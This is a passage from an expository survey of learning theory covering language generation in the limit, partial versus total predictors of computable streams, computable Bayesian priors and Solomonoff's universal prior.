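The success of language models, which learn to write grammatical sentences largely from examples of text, revived interest in Gold's game. One response has been to give the learner richer data. In work by Peng and colleagues, cited in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), the learner also sees traces of the computation that accepts each string, which makes much larger classes identifiable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept the same data but changed the task. After each example, their learner must produce a string that the adversary has not yet shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the true language. All the languages are infinite, so there is always a new string to produce.

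They proved that one algorithm succeeds on every countable class of languages. One of their examples is the class of all arithmetic progressions of integers, both those that have a first member and go up forever and those that extend in both directions. The set of all integers is in the class but has no tell-tale, because any finite part of it also fits the progression that starts at that part's smallest member and goes up in steps of 1. No learner can therefore identify the class. But after 5 and 8 have appeared, 11, 14, 17 and so on must belong to the true language, whichever it is, so a generator can output them.

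For most classes, the languages that fit the examples may have no unseen string in common, so the generator has to risk outputting a string outside the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method lists the languages and, at step t, considers the first t, discarding any that lack one of the examples. It calls a surviving language critical if every earlier survivor contains it, so each critical language contains all the later critical ones. The generator outputs an unseen member of the last critical language.

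Suppose the true language K is at position z. Any earlier language that does not contain all of K drops out when one of the members it lacks appears. After that, every remaining earlier language contains K, so K is critical and stays critical. The last critical language is then either K or a subset of K, so the output is valid. The generator may never find out which language is K. If it settles on the wrong language, that language is too small, so the output is still valid, but the same error would make identification fail.

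No program can decide in general whether one infinite set contains another, so the final version of the algorithm compares increasingly large finite portions of the languages as the game goes on. It needs only correct answers to questions of the form "is this string in the ith language?" *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports Charikar and Pabbaraju's result that such answers are not enough for a stronger kind of success, in which the number of examples needed depends on the language but not on the order of the examples.

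### How much of the language comes out

A generator can satisfy this definition with a very narrow range of outputs. For example, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may keep moving to smaller and smaller languages, so that its outputs make up a vanishing fraction of K. Requiring a generator to produce all of K is too strong in general, because earlier work had shown full coverage to be as hard as identification, as Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) note in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*.

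Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, determined what is possible in between. They list the members of K in a fixed order and ask what fraction of the first N the generator ever outputs. The lower density is the lower limit of this fraction as N grows. They proved that one algorithm achieves a lower density of at least 1/2 for every countable class. No algorithm can guarantee more, because an adversary can show about half the strings before the generator outputs them, even if the generator knows K from the start.

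Kleinberg and Wei also let the adversary withhold part of the language forever. If the adversary reveals an infinite subset with lower density α in K, the algorithm still guarantees a lower density of α/2, again the best possible. The generator must now combine candidates. Suppose again that each set in the class leaves out one whole number, and that K leaves out an odd number but the adversary shows only even ones. The generator cannot name any set in the class that is sure to lie inside K. It can still generate safely from the intersection of several sets, and Kleinberg and Wei prove that finite intersections are always enough.

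A guarantee of one half averages coverage over long initial portions of the language, so it allows long stretches with little coverage. Kleinberg (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, uses lower Banach density, a stricter measure of coverage in long windows anywhere in the list, and finds that sparse holes can appear under this measure. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) proves that, for one class of languages, if an eventually valid generator guarantees density x on one particular language and density y on every other, then x + y is at most 1/2. A guarantee of one half on that language therefore leaves no positive guarantee for the others, and an equal guarantee for all can be at most 1/4.

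### Allowing errors forever

The results so far require invalid outputs to stop eventually. Strauss and colleagues let them continue as long as their share of all outputs tends to zero. This looser requirement helps when the adversary withholds much of the language K. If the part she reveals has upper density β in K, their generator covers at least 1 − β of K. When she reveals a tenth of K, the guaranteed coverage is nine tenths, up from one twentieth under the stricter requirement.

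The method mixes safe outputs with rare exploration. For example, at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a generator could output the next unused string from a list of all possible strings, valid or not. By step n it would have explored at most log₂ n times, which is fewer than 20 times in the first million steps, so the share of errors tends to zero. Yet it would eventually output every string that the adversary never reveals. Strauss and colleagues also show that coverage can reach 1 if any fixed share of the generator's outputs may be repeats. Where the adversary reveals the whole language, the generator can copy the adversary's examples.

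For countable classes, errors are never necessary in the long run. They become important for uncountable ones, which Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied. Among their theorems are these:

- Some class defeats every generator that must stop making errors, but a generator succeeds on it if errors may continue at a rate that tends to zero.
- For every rate β above 0 and up to 1, some class allows generation with a long-run error rate of β but no lower.
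- For every such β and every density α from 0 to 1/2, some class allows generation with error rate β and lower density α. No generator achieves a lower error rate on that class, and none achieves a higher density at any error rate.

The last two hold even if the generator may never repeat itself.

Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that on some classes an adversary can keep any given generator from ever producing a correct string. The class of all infinite sets of whole numbers is one example. The adversary shows 1 and waits for the generator's output. She then shows a number larger than any that either of them has produced, waits again, and so on. The numbers she shows form an infinite set that contains none of the generator's outputs.

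If the generator is a program, this set is computable, because we can find out whether n belongs to it by running the game until the adversary's numbers pass n. Every computable generator therefore fails completely on some computable infinite set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method succeeds on all such sets, since there are only countably many, but it needs an oracle that answers membership questions for the whole list. Gold's contrast between computable and unrestricted learners thus also holds for generation, even though the learner no longer has to name a rule.

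## Predictors that may fail to answer, and learning by enumeration

A computable learner that names rules can learn no more if it is allowed to run forever without answering, because it can always repeat an old guess while it works on a new one. A predictor cannot reuse its last prediction this way, since that prediction was about a bit that has already appeared. In the early 1970s Jānis Bārzdiņš and Kārlis Podnieks, two computer scientists in Riga, found that partial predictors, which may fail to answer, can learn far more than total ones, which always answer.

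Learning a stream here means extrapolating it, so a partial predictor can hang a finite number of times and still learn the stream if it always answers correctly from some point on.

### What total predictors can learn

A class of streams is effectively countable if one program can generate a list that contains the whole class and possibly other streams. Given any k and n, the program prints the nth bit of the kth stream on the list and stops. In 1972 Bārzdiņš proved that some total predictor learns every stream in a class if and only if the class is effectively countable.

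A predictor that always answers can be turned into a list of computable streams that includes every stream it learns. Each finite string of bits produces one stream on the list, by running the predictor on the string, adding the predicted bit to the end, and repeating forever. The stream is computable because the predictor always answers. If the predictor learns a stream, its predictions are all correct after its last mistake, so starting from the part of the stream up to and including that mistake reproduces the whole stream. For the predictor that always answers 0, the list consists of all the streams that end in zeros forever.

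A predictor can use the first listed stream that fits the data, but if none fits, its search never ends. We can prevent this by inserting, between the streams on the list, every stream that consists of a finite string followed by zeros. Whatever the data, some stream on the longer list fits them, so the predictor always answers. It learns each listed stream by eliminating the false ones that come earlier on the list.

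No such list contains every computable stream, by a diagonal argument. The stream whose kth bit is the opposite of the kth bit of the kth listed stream is computable but differs from every stream on the list.

Effectively countable classes can be very large. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, reports that a class is effectively countable exactly when there is one computable time limit t(n) such that every stream in the class has a program that finds the nth bit within t(n) steps, for all but finitely many n. Given the limit, we can build a list by running every program for t(n) + c steps at position n, for every constant c, and writing 0 if it has not produced a bit by then. Given a list, we can let t(n) be the longest time the listing program needs for the nth bit of any of the first n streams.

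Lenore and Manuel Blum concluded in an early study of these questions, published in 1975, that the streams a total predictor can learn are "the ones that can be computed rapidly". "Rapidly" is used loosely here, since the time bound t can be any computable function. For example, a single total predictor can learn every stream whose nth bit takes at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps to compute.

### A game against the predictor

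A total predictor can go beyond effectively countable classes if it only has to meet a weaker standard. Podnieks (1974), in *Comparing various concepts of function prediction. Part 1*, studied predictors that need only be right with a certain frequency. For example, a predictor that always answers 1 has an error rate that tends to 0 on every computable stream in which the share of zeros tends to 0, though its errors may never stop.

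No total predictor learns this whole class. Putnam's original construction defeats any candidate by ending each run of ones with a zero once the predictor expects another 1. The only change needed is to make the jth run longer than 2ʲ, so that zeros become rare. Each run ends because streams that end in ones forever also belong to the class, so a predictor that learned the class would eventually expect another 1.

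This class is not effectively countable, but it is small in a looser sense, which we can define with a game. Two players build a stream by taking turns adding one or more bits. Player 1 wants the finished stream to belong to a given class of computable streams, and Player 2 wants to keep it out. That given class is effectively meagre if Player 2 has a computable strategy that wins whatever Player 1 does.

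Every effectively countable class is effectively meagre, because in round k Player 2 can make the stream differ from the kth stream on the list. The union of two effectively meagre classes is effectively meagre, since Player 2 can use the two winning strategies in alternate rounds. But the class of all computable streams is not effectively meagre. If Player 2 follows a program and Player 1 adds a 0 in every round, the finished stream is computable, so Player 1 wins.

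Player 2 can defeat any total predictor, even one that only has to beat chance. A predictor beats chance on a stream if, from some point on, its error rate stays below some fixed number less than one half. In each round, Player 2 runs the predictor and adds the opposite of each prediction until fewer than a third of all the predictions so far have been right. If the predictor was right about the first 1,000 bits, for example, 2,001 contrary bits are enough. Player 1 can let the predictor recover between rounds, but Player 2 brings its success rate below a third again in every round, so the predictor does not beat chance on the finished stream.

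It follows that the streams on which a total predictor beats chance form an effectively meagre class. Lance Fortnow and colleagues proved this in 1998 for the streams that a total predictor learns, and Belot extended the result to the weaker standard of beating chance.

### Streams that describe themselves

Some partial predictors learn classes that are not effectively meagre. The standard example, from Bārzdiņš and the Blums, is the class of self-describing streams. Suppose we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. A stream is self-describing if it opens with k zeros and then a 1, and program k computes the whole stream.

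One partial predictor learns every self-describing stream. It predicts 0 until the first 1 appears, then counts the zeros before it and runs the program with that number to find each later bit. Its only mistake is at the first 1. It may hang on other streams. For example, if program 5 never stops, the predictor gives no answer after 000001. It never hangs on a self-describing stream, so it benefits only from being allowed to hang on other streams.

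The existence of self-describing streams follows from the logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. Kleene proved that if a computable procedure T turns the number of any program into the number of a program, then there is some e for which program e and program T(e) do exactly the same thing.

To prove this, for each x let D(x) be the number of a program that runs program x on input x, reads the output as a program number, and then does whatever that program does. We can compute D(x) from x, so some program v outputs T(D(x)) on every input x. Program D(v) runs program v on input v, obtains T(D(v)), and then does what program T(D(v)) does. So e = D(v) has the required property.

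Let X be any computable stream, and let T(k) be the number of a program that computes k zeros, then a 1, then X. By the theorem, there is an e such that program e computes e zeros, then a 1, then X, so this stream is self-describing. Every computable stream, however complicated, therefore occurs inside a self-describing one, after an opening that encodes the number of a program for the whole stream.

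Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, use this fact to show that no program can list all self-describing sequences of numbers. For bits, if a program could list all self-describing streams, we could delete the first m bits of each stream, for every m, and get a list of all computable streams, which is impossible. So by Bārzdiņš's theorem, no total predictor learns every self-describing stream.

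Let T(k) be the number of a program that writes k zeros and a 1, then always writes the opposite of what the total predictor predicts. The predictor always answers, so this gives a computable stream for every k. For the stream to be self-describing, the program must begin by writing its own number, which we do not know until the program is complete. The recursion theorem solves this problem by giving an e for which programs e and T(e) write the same stream. The total predictor is wrong about every bit of this stream after the first 1, while the partial predictor makes just one mistake.

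The same construction does not work against the partial predictor. To find its next bit, program e would have to run the predictor, which would run program e to find the same bit, and so on forever. The program never gets past the opening, so it does not produce a stream.

Fortnow and colleagues used the recursion theorem to show that the self-describing streams are not effectively meagre. Whatever program Player 2 follows, Player 1 can choose a number k and add k zeros and then a 1 in every round. Each k produces a computable stream, and some k produces a self-describing one, so Player 1 wins by choosing that k.

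### Two learnable classes with an unlearnable union

Any two total predictors can be combined into another total predictor that learns everything either of them learns. This works because each learns only streams on some list, and a program can merge the two lists. The Blums found that partial predictors cannot always be combined in this way.

One partial predictor learns the self-describing streams, and a predictor that always answers 0 learns the streams that are zero from some point on. If a single predictor learned both classes, Player 2 could win the game for their union. After each of Player 1's moves, she runs the predictor on many possible continuations in parallel until it answers on one of them. This search must succeed because the string so far followed by endless zeros is in the union, so the predictor eventually answers on it. She then adds that continuation, followed by the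 opposite of the predictor's answer.

The predictor makes infinitely many mistakes on the finished stream, so the stream is not in the union. The union would therefore be effectively meagre, and so would the self-describing streams within it. But the self-describing streams are not effectively meagre, so no single predictor learns both classes. The same reasoning shows that no partial predictor learns all computable streams, as Podnieks proved.

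The obstacle is that no program can recognize every program that hangs, which is also why no single learner can identify the similar pair of classes. *Inductive Inference*, a collection of computer-checked proofs, confirms that two learnable classes can have an unlearnable union under each of the several standards of identification it covers.

### Podnieks's predictor

A single partial predictor can predict every computable stream with only rare errors. The method comes from *Comparing various concepts of function prediction. Part 2* (Podnieks, 1975). After n bits, the predictor runs the programs numbered up to log₂ n in parallel until one of them has reproduced all n bits and produced the next one, which becomes the prediction. Program 20, for example, is first run after about a million bits.

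Suppose program N computes the stream. The predictor may hang or be wrong during the first 2ᴺ bits. After that it always answers, because program N will finish if no other program finishes first. A program that predicts wrongly no longer fits the data, so the predictor never uses it again. The predictor has considered at most about log₂ n programs by the nth bit, so it fails at most about 2ᴺ + log₂ n times in n bits. If N is 10, that is at most about 1,044 failures in the first million bits, or 0.1%, and at most about 1,054 in the first billion.

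By contrast, every total predictor does no better than chance on some computable stream. Podnieks's predictor may still make mistakes forever, because it keeps adding new programs, and some of them fit all the data so far and then predict the next bit wrongly. The guarantee can also start very late. If N is 100, it covers nothing before bit 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰.

Such a predictor also has no limit on how long it takes to answer. During the early bits, nobody can tell whether it is slow or has hung. If it answers 0 whenever it misses a computable deadline, it becomes a total predictor, and some computable stream makes it wrong at every step.

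### Predicting with the simplest hypothesis that fits

Learning by enumeration means going through a list of candidates that one program can generate, perhaps in order of simplicity, and predicting with the first that fits the data. This method can reproduce any total predictor. We extend each finite string into an infinite stream by repeatedly appending the predictor's answer, then list the streams in order of the length of their starting strings. The first stream that fits data x started from a string no longer than x, so its next bit is the predictor's answer after x.

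Partial predictors can do much more than this, but being partial does not help a learner by enumeration learn any stream that is not on its list. Such a learner hangs when no listed stream fits the data. On an unlisted stream, either this eventually happens and the learner never answers again, or every stream it relies on eventually gives a wrong bit. The learner cannot even beat chance on every computable stream. If some string fits no listed stream, the learner fails on every stream that begins with that string. If every string fits a listed stream, the learner is total, and it fails on a computable stream built by diagonalizing against it.

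Belot gives an example in which the class is effectively meagre and a partial predictor can learn all of it, but no learner by enumeration can beat chance on all of it. It contains two kinds of stream:

- self-describing streams that never have two zeros in a row after the first 1
- streams that begin with any finite string that follows the same rule about zeros, and then continue with zeros forever

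A partial predictor can predict zeros until the first 1 appears, then run the program that the opening indicates. If two zeros in a row appear after that 1, it goes back to predicting zeros.

We use the recursion theorem to build a self-describing stream that defeats a learner by enumeration. After the opening, every 0 is followed by a 1, and every 1 is followed by the opposite of the learner's prediction, so the learner is right about at most half of these bits. If the learner hangs, the construction stops, but adding endless zeros to the bits built so far gives another stream in the class. Another kind of partial predictor could start answering again once it saw two zeros in a row, but a learner by enumeration cannot, because data that fit nothing on its list still fit nothing when more bits arrive.

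These failures occur because the learner needs a list on which every entry is a complete stream. They occur whatever the order of the list, so a preference for simplicity does not cause them. If the learner instead went through all programs, from the simplest up, a program that hung would block every later one. Podnieks's predictor avoids this by using whichever suitable program finishes first, even if it is not the simplest.

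Enumeration can also make far more mistakes on a stream in its list than a weighted vote among the listed streams that still fit. In *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks give weights for which the vote makes little more than log₂ n mistakes on the nth stream when n is large. Even with the simple weights 1/(n(n + 1)), the vote makes at most 39 mistakes on the millionth stream, while enumeration may make 999,999.

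Making fewer mistakes can require much more computation. Podnieks (1977), in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, proved that predictors that make about log₂ n mistakes can take time 2 to the power 2ᶜᵐ, for some constant c, to make the mth prediction. A weighted vote is a form of Bayesian prediction, and Belot shows that computable Bayesians can match any partial predictor if they are not required to become confident.

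### Do the results depend on coding tricks?

Self-describing streams look contrived because their opening bits encode the answer, and a predictor can use it only if it has the right numbering of programs. Belot replies that Podnieks's predictor does not rely on any hidden code, yet its error rate tends to zero on every computable stream, which no total predictor can match. This answers the objection for error rates, but not for learning in the stricter sense, where errors must stop.

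Stephan and Zeugmann's *On the Uniform Learnability of Approximations to Non-Recursive Functions* gives a less artificial example for the stricter sense, using a class that the Blums had defined. The class contains a stream for each program p that stops on every input and never takes less time on a larger input than on a smaller one. Bit x of the stream is 1 if program x, run on its own number, stops within the time that p takes on input x, and 0 otherwise. Each stream approximates the halting problem, and none contains a code for its own program.

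A learner can identify these streams by using their errors about halting. No computable stream solves the halting problem, so infinitely many zeros in each stream belong to programs that stop, but only after p's time limit. Suppose bit x is 0 and the learner finds that program x stops after y steps. Then p must take fewer than y steps on input x and on every smaller input. The learner can discard any candidate for p that takes longer, which eventually removes every candidate that runs forever on some input. Other wrong candidates are discarded when they give a wrong bit. Once the learner settles on a correct program, a partial predictor can run it to get every later bit.

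Stephan and Zeugmann proved that this class is not effectively countable. If there were a computable list of all its streams, we could use it to compute a function that eventually exceeds the running time of every suitable p. No such function exists, because for any computable function some suitable p takes longer. So no total predictor learns the class, although a partial one does. This result does not depend on self-describing streams.

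Bārzdiņš had suggested excluding coding tricks by requiring that a class remain learnable under every computable transformation of its members, since a suitable transformation would remove any hidden code. But Stephan and Zeugmann showed that the approximations to the halting problem also fail this test, so it excludes some natural classes along with the contrived ones.

These streams are natural to a logician but still unusual. If one computable time limit, however generous, covers every stream in a class, a total predictor can learn the class, so for learning in the strict sense, partial predictors have an advantage only on classes that no such limit covers.

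## What a computable Bayesian can and cannot become confident of

A Bayesian with a computable prior learns a stream confidently if the probability it assigns to the actual next bit tends to 1, and only diffidently if that probability is merely always above one half from some point on. Confident learners can learn exactly what total predictors can, while diffident learners can match any partial predictor.

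In this section a prior gives every finite string a positive probability, so a reasoner always has a next-bit probability, whatever the data.

### Confidence requires a total predictor

Belot proves that some computable prior confidently learns every stream in a class if and only if some total predictor learns every stream in it.

Suppose first that we have a total predictor. One program can then list all the streams the predictor learns, along with enough others that every finite string begins at least one stream on the list. We give the kth stream the weight 9/10ᵏ, so the weights (0.9, 0.09, 0.009, ...) add up to 1. These weights define a prior, which is computable because the first k streams determine the probability of any string to within 10⁻ᵏ. The prior confidently learns every stream on the list because each has a positive weight.

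For the other direction, we have to turn a computable prior into a predictor that always answers. A program that can only approximate a probability will never finish comparing it with 1/2 if the two are equal. So the predictor can't just predict 0 when the probability of 0 is above 1/2 and 1 when it is below.

The solution is to compare the prior's probability of a 0 with a threshold that it never equals, whatever the data. Belot computes such a threshold digit by digit, and narrowing an interval works equally well. We list all finite strings and start with the interval from 0.6 to 0.7. At step n, we approximate the probability of a 0 after the nth string, with an error of less than a sixth of the interval's width. If the approximation is at or below the midpoint, we keep only the right third of the interval. Otherwise, we keep only the left third. Either way, the true probability lies outside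 the part we keep. The intervals shrink to a computable number that differs from all of these probabilities.

The new predictor predicts 0 if the probability of a 0 is above the threshold and 1 if it is below. The probability never equals the threshold, so the comparison always ends. On a stream that the prior learns confidently, the probability of a 0 eventually stays close to 1 before each 0 and close to 0 before each 1. From then on, the probability is always on the correct side of the threshold, so the predictor learns the stream.

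A computable prior can therefore confidently learn any effectively countable class. But none confidently learns every self-describing stream, because no total predictor does.

The same limit holds if a prior only has to become confident outside some set of positions that makes up less than half of the stream. The threshold predictor is then wrong only at those positions, apart from a finite number of other mistakes, so it beats chance. The streams on which a total predictor beats chance form an effectively meagre class. Since the class of self-describing streams is not effectively meagre, the prior still fails on some self-describing streams.

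### How a prior can copy any predictor

These limits disappear if the reasoner only has to favour the correct bit, however slightly. For any predictor, total or partial, Belot constructs a computable prior that favours the predictor's bit whenever the predictor outputs one.

To find the probability that the next bit is 0, we run the predictor on the data so far. If it outputs 0 after k steps, the probability is 1/2 + 1/10ᵏ⁺¹, and if it outputs 1 after k steps, the probability is 1/2 − 1/10ᵏ⁺¹. If it never outputs a bit, the probability is exactly 1/2. For example, an output of 0 after three steps gives 0.5001. A program can compute this probability to any precision without determining whether the predictor will ever output a bit. If there is no output after m steps, the program can report 1/2, because a later output would change the probability by less than 10⁻ᵐ. Multiplying the probabilities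 of successive bits gives the prior probability of a string.

Some computable prior therefore diffidently learns every self-describing stream. Another computable prior copies Podnieks's predictor, so on every computable stream, the fraction of bits where it fails to favour the correct value tends to zero. The only computation that may still run forever is comparing this prior's probability with 1/2 to find out which value it favours.

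The copying prior is also of little use for betting, because it never gives a bit a probability above 0.51. If a bookmaker offered even-money bets of one dollar on each bit and charged three cents a bet, a reasoner with this prior would refuse every bet, even on a stream where it always favours the correct bit. The probabilities get closer to 1/2 as the data grow, because a predictor that reads all n bits needs at least n steps. Measured by logarithmic loss, the reasoner's total advantage over a fair-coin predictor is less than a tenth of a binary digit, however long the stream.

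### Why the hesitation remains

Other priors can become more confident than this, but only within limits. Suppose a prior always gives a 0 the probability 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. We can always compute whether that probability is above 0.6, which gives a total predictor that learns every stream the prior learns diffidently.

The same reasoning applies if there is a fixed ε > 0 such that, on every stream in a class, the prior's probabilities come within ε of 1/2 only finitely often. We then choose a threshold between 1/2 and 1/2 + ε that the prior's probabilities never equal. Therefore, if a prior diffidently learns a class that no total predictor can learn, then for every ε > 0 the class contains a stream on which the prior's probabilities come within ε of 1/2 infinitely often.

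Belot's results imply that such reasoners can hesitate frequently, although he describes them as "occasionally very nearly uncertain". Take a computable prior that diffidently learns every self-describing stream, and a threshold between 0.5 and 0.501 that its probabilities never equal. The threshold predictor is total, so it fails to beat chance on some self-describing stream. After some point on that stream, the predictor makes mistakes only when the prior's probability of a 0 lies between 1/2 and the threshold. At arbitrarily late times, the probability has therefore been in this narrow band for almost half of all the bits so far, or more.

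### Knowing that the stream is computable

A Bayesian who knows that a program is producing the data would normally give probability 1 to the set of computable streams. That set is countable, so the Bayesian must divide all of the probability among individual streams. Belot proves that no computable prior of this kind diffidently learns every self-describing stream.

The proof uses the game in which Player 2 tries to keep the finished stream out of a class, here the streams that the prior diffidently learns. Every finite string has positive probability, so every string begins some stream with positive weight. On that stream, the probability of the actual next bit tends to 1. On each turn, Player 2 can therefore find a continuation after which the prior clearly favours one bit, and she adds that continuation followed by the other bit. The prior favours the wrong bit infinitely often on the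 finished stream, so it does not learn that stream. The class is therefore effectively meagre and cannot include every self-describing stream.

The proof requires only that, after any data, the reasoner gives positive probability to the stream's being computable, so being almost certain that it is computable does not avoid the result. If a computable prior diffidently learns every self-describing stream, then after some possible data it must give probability 0 to the stream's being computable.

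A reasoner with the copying prior starts in this position. The first n bits of any stream have probability at most 0.51ⁿ, so each stream has probability 0, and so does the countable set of all computable streams. For a similar reason, the reasoner is certain that it will infinitely often fail to favour the actual bit, even though on many computable streams it will fail only finitely many times. In a passage about simpler problems that Belot quotes, the statistician Leonard Savage wrote that with abundant data a person "is almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth", and knows this in advance. A reasoner with the copying prior neither becomes convinced of the truth nor expects to succeed.

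It is not known whether any computable prior that divides its probability among individual streams meets the weaker standard of an error rate that tends to zero on every computable stream. Belot conjectures that none does.

The copying prior gives the computable streams a total probability of 0 because of countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of countably many separate possibilities add up to the probability of the whole. Bruno de Finetti rejected this rule because he wanted to allow a fair lottery over all whole numbers, in which each number has probability 0 but one of them is certain to win. A reasoner that requires only finite additivity can likewise give each computable stream probability 0 and still be certain that the stream it observes is computable, while keeping the copying prior's probabilities for finite strings. This is consistent because every finite string begins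 some computable stream.

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild argues that bounded reasoners cannot have beliefs of this kind, citing a proof that no merely finitely additive probability is computable. In the proof, the program receives each event as an endless list of facts about it. Suppose the program is computing probabilities for the lottery and has learned that an event contains the numbers from 1 to m. It must commit to an estimate at some point, but the facts so far fit both the set {1, ..., m}, which has probability 0, and the set of all numbers, which has probability 1.

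This result depends on how the program receives the events. If a set has a finite description, such as "every number except 4 and 7", a program can immediately answer 1 when the set leaves out finitely many numbers and 0 when the set is finite. Finite descriptions are also enough for events that combine finite strings with the claim that the stream is computable. A computable reasoner can therefore escape the dilemma by giving up countable additivity, but this achieves little because the added certainty does not change its predictions.

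### Naming the most probable hypothesis

Earlier work on computable Bayesians dealt with identification, in which the learner has to name a rule. Juhl (1993) proved in *Bayesianism and Reliable Scientific Inquiry* that every solvable problem of a general type has a prior that solves it, but that this fails for computationally bounded agents. Belot notes that Bayesian learning in this setting is essentially learning by enumeration. The data either eliminate a candidate stream or leave it in, and the survivors keep their relative weights, so the most probable hypothesis is always the first survivor in an order fixed at the start.

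A Bayesian of this kind also never names a hypothesis that the data contradict. Rolf Wiehagen showed in 1976 that a computable learner can solve some problems only if it sometimes names such a hypothesis.

Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988), in *Mechanical Learners Pay a Price for Bayesianism*, found a problem that an uncomputable Bayesian or a computable non-Bayesian can solve. A computable learner can also behave as a Bayesian on this problem, but then it cannot solve it.

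In an example from Roy (2011), *Computability, inference and modeling in probabilistic programming*, a program and one of four descriptions based on it are chosen at random, and the learner sees random draws from the set described. Two of the descriptions always give the same set, and the other two give either that set or that set with one extra symbol. The sets differ exactly when the program stops on more than two inputs, which no program can decide in all cases. With positive probability, the computable Bayesian switches forever between two correct descriptions of the same set.

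As Roy points out, this learner would succeed under a looser standard that lets it keep switching between correct answers. The failure therefore depends on requiring the learner to settle on one of them. It does not arise in prediction, because any two correct programs for a stream give the same next bit.

*A note on the use of probabilities by mechanical learners* (Martin and Osherson, 1995) studies a learner that watches an endless series of coin tosses and must determine, with probability 1, whether the series belongs to a given set. An unrestricted learner can succeed by calculating, at each stage, the probability that the series belongs to the set. For some sets, however, a computable learner that calculates these probabilities does worse than the best computable learner that does not, even though a program could calculate them.

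### When updating itself is uncomputable

Updating a computable prior on bits is straightforward, because P(xb) and P(x) are both computable and P(x) is positive, so we can compute their ratio. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, studied cases in which the reasoner learns the exact value of a real number. When that value has probability 0, the ratio is undefined, and we need a more general definition of conditional probability.

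In the simplest example, someone tosses a fair coin. After heads, she picks a fraction between 0 and 1 from a list, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After tails, she picks a real number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random. Given the exact number, the probability of heads is 1 if the number is a fraction and 0 if it is irrational. A program that reads the digits one by one can never determine which kind it has, since any finite number of digits fits numbers of both kinds. It can still give an answer that is close to correct on average.

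Their main theorem covers conditional probabilities without such jumps. The construction behind it picks a program n at random and then produces an endless stream of bits. If program n never stops, all the bits are fair coin tosses. If it stops after k steps, the bit at position k is 0 with probability 2/3, and the rest are fair. A program can generate this stream by running program n for k steps to decide how to produce the bit at position k. It can also compute the probability of each n given any finite number of initial bits.

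The reasoner's probability for n is computable at every finite stage, but its limit, the probability of n given the whole stream, is not. A 0 at position k counts in favour of the programs that stop after k steps, so the limit depends on which programs stop and when. Ackerman and colleagues prove that any device able to compute these limits on a set of streams with total probability above 5/6 would solve the halting problem.

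They also prove that no general-purpose program for conditioning can work. Given any program that reports only true facts about conditional probabilities, and any computable distribution, they use the recursion theorem to find another description of the same distribution for which the program reports nothing informative about a chosen case. This matters for probabilistic programming languages, whose users write statistical models as programs and want the language to do the conditioning automatically.

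Conditioning is computable in many practical cases, including discrete data and measurements with independent noise that has a bounded, computable density.

### What Bayesianism costs

A computable prior can copy any predictor, so being Bayesian doesn't limit what a computable learner can learn. But the copying prior is Bayesian only in form, and the predictor does all the learning. How far the prior's probability is from 1/2 depends on how long the predictor took to answer, not on the strength of the evidence. A quick guess therefore gets a higher probability than a well-tested pattern that takes longer to compute.

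As Belot says, powerful computable Bayesians give up some confidence and some use of what they know. They do so only for classes that no single computable time limit covers. A Bayesian with a computable prior can confidently learn every stream computable within such a limit while giving probability 1 to the stream's being computable. Abandoning Bayesianism would not make a computable learner more confident, since a partial predictor outputs only a bit and expresses no confidence. In these respects, the computable Bayesian falls short only of an ideal Bayesian that no program can implement.

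Lopez-Wild argues that we should not hold real reasoners to that ideal, because no one is obliged to do what no program can do. This position falls between Jennifer Carr's defence of ideal norms and David Thorstad's view that what is rational for someone depends on their abilities. The same standard applies to every reasoner who can do no more than a program can, because they all share the same limits. It would excuse a reasoner for not being confident about all the self-describing streams, but not for missing any particular one, because for each stream there is a computable prior that confidently learns it. Lopez-Wild leaves open what should replace conditionalization where no program can carry it out.

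Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, take a more favourable view. They argue that computable probability is a good model of realistic Bayesians, and they study convergence to the truth on streams that are typical by the reasoner's own prior. This result does not help the copying prior, which gives probability 0 to every computable stream it was designed to learn, because a computable stream with probability 0 is never typical. Solomonoff's universal prior avoids this problem by giving every computable stream a positive weight, but it is not computable.

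## Solomonoff's universal prior and why it does not escape

Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, put Solomonoff's universal prior into rigorous form around 1970. Sterkenburg quotes a textbook in which Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write that the approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. No program can compute the prior, so much depends on how close to computable it is.

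### A mixture of all computable measures

A computable prior can also serve as a hypothesis about the source of the data, and in that role it is known as a computable measure. One such measure describes a fair coin, another a coin that lands heads a third of the time, and another puts all its probability on the digits of π. There are only countably many, so we can number them μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and give each a positive weight w(i), with weights that add up to 1. The mixture ξ gives a string x the probability

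ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + ...

No term in this sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w(i)μᵢ(x) for every i and x. We say that one probability assignment dominates another if it never falls below a fixed fraction of the other, so ξ dominates every μᵢ.

Dominance limits how badly the mixture can predict. A predictor's total logarithmic loss on x is −log₂ of the probability that its prior gives to x. The mixture's loss minus the loss of μᵢ is

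log₂(μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ −log₂ w(i).

If w(i) is one in a thousand, the mixture never falls more than 10 binary digits behind μᵢ, on any stream of any length. This bound holds wherever the data come from. Sterkenburg compares it to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which was that induction is not guaranteed to succeed, but will succeed if any method can.

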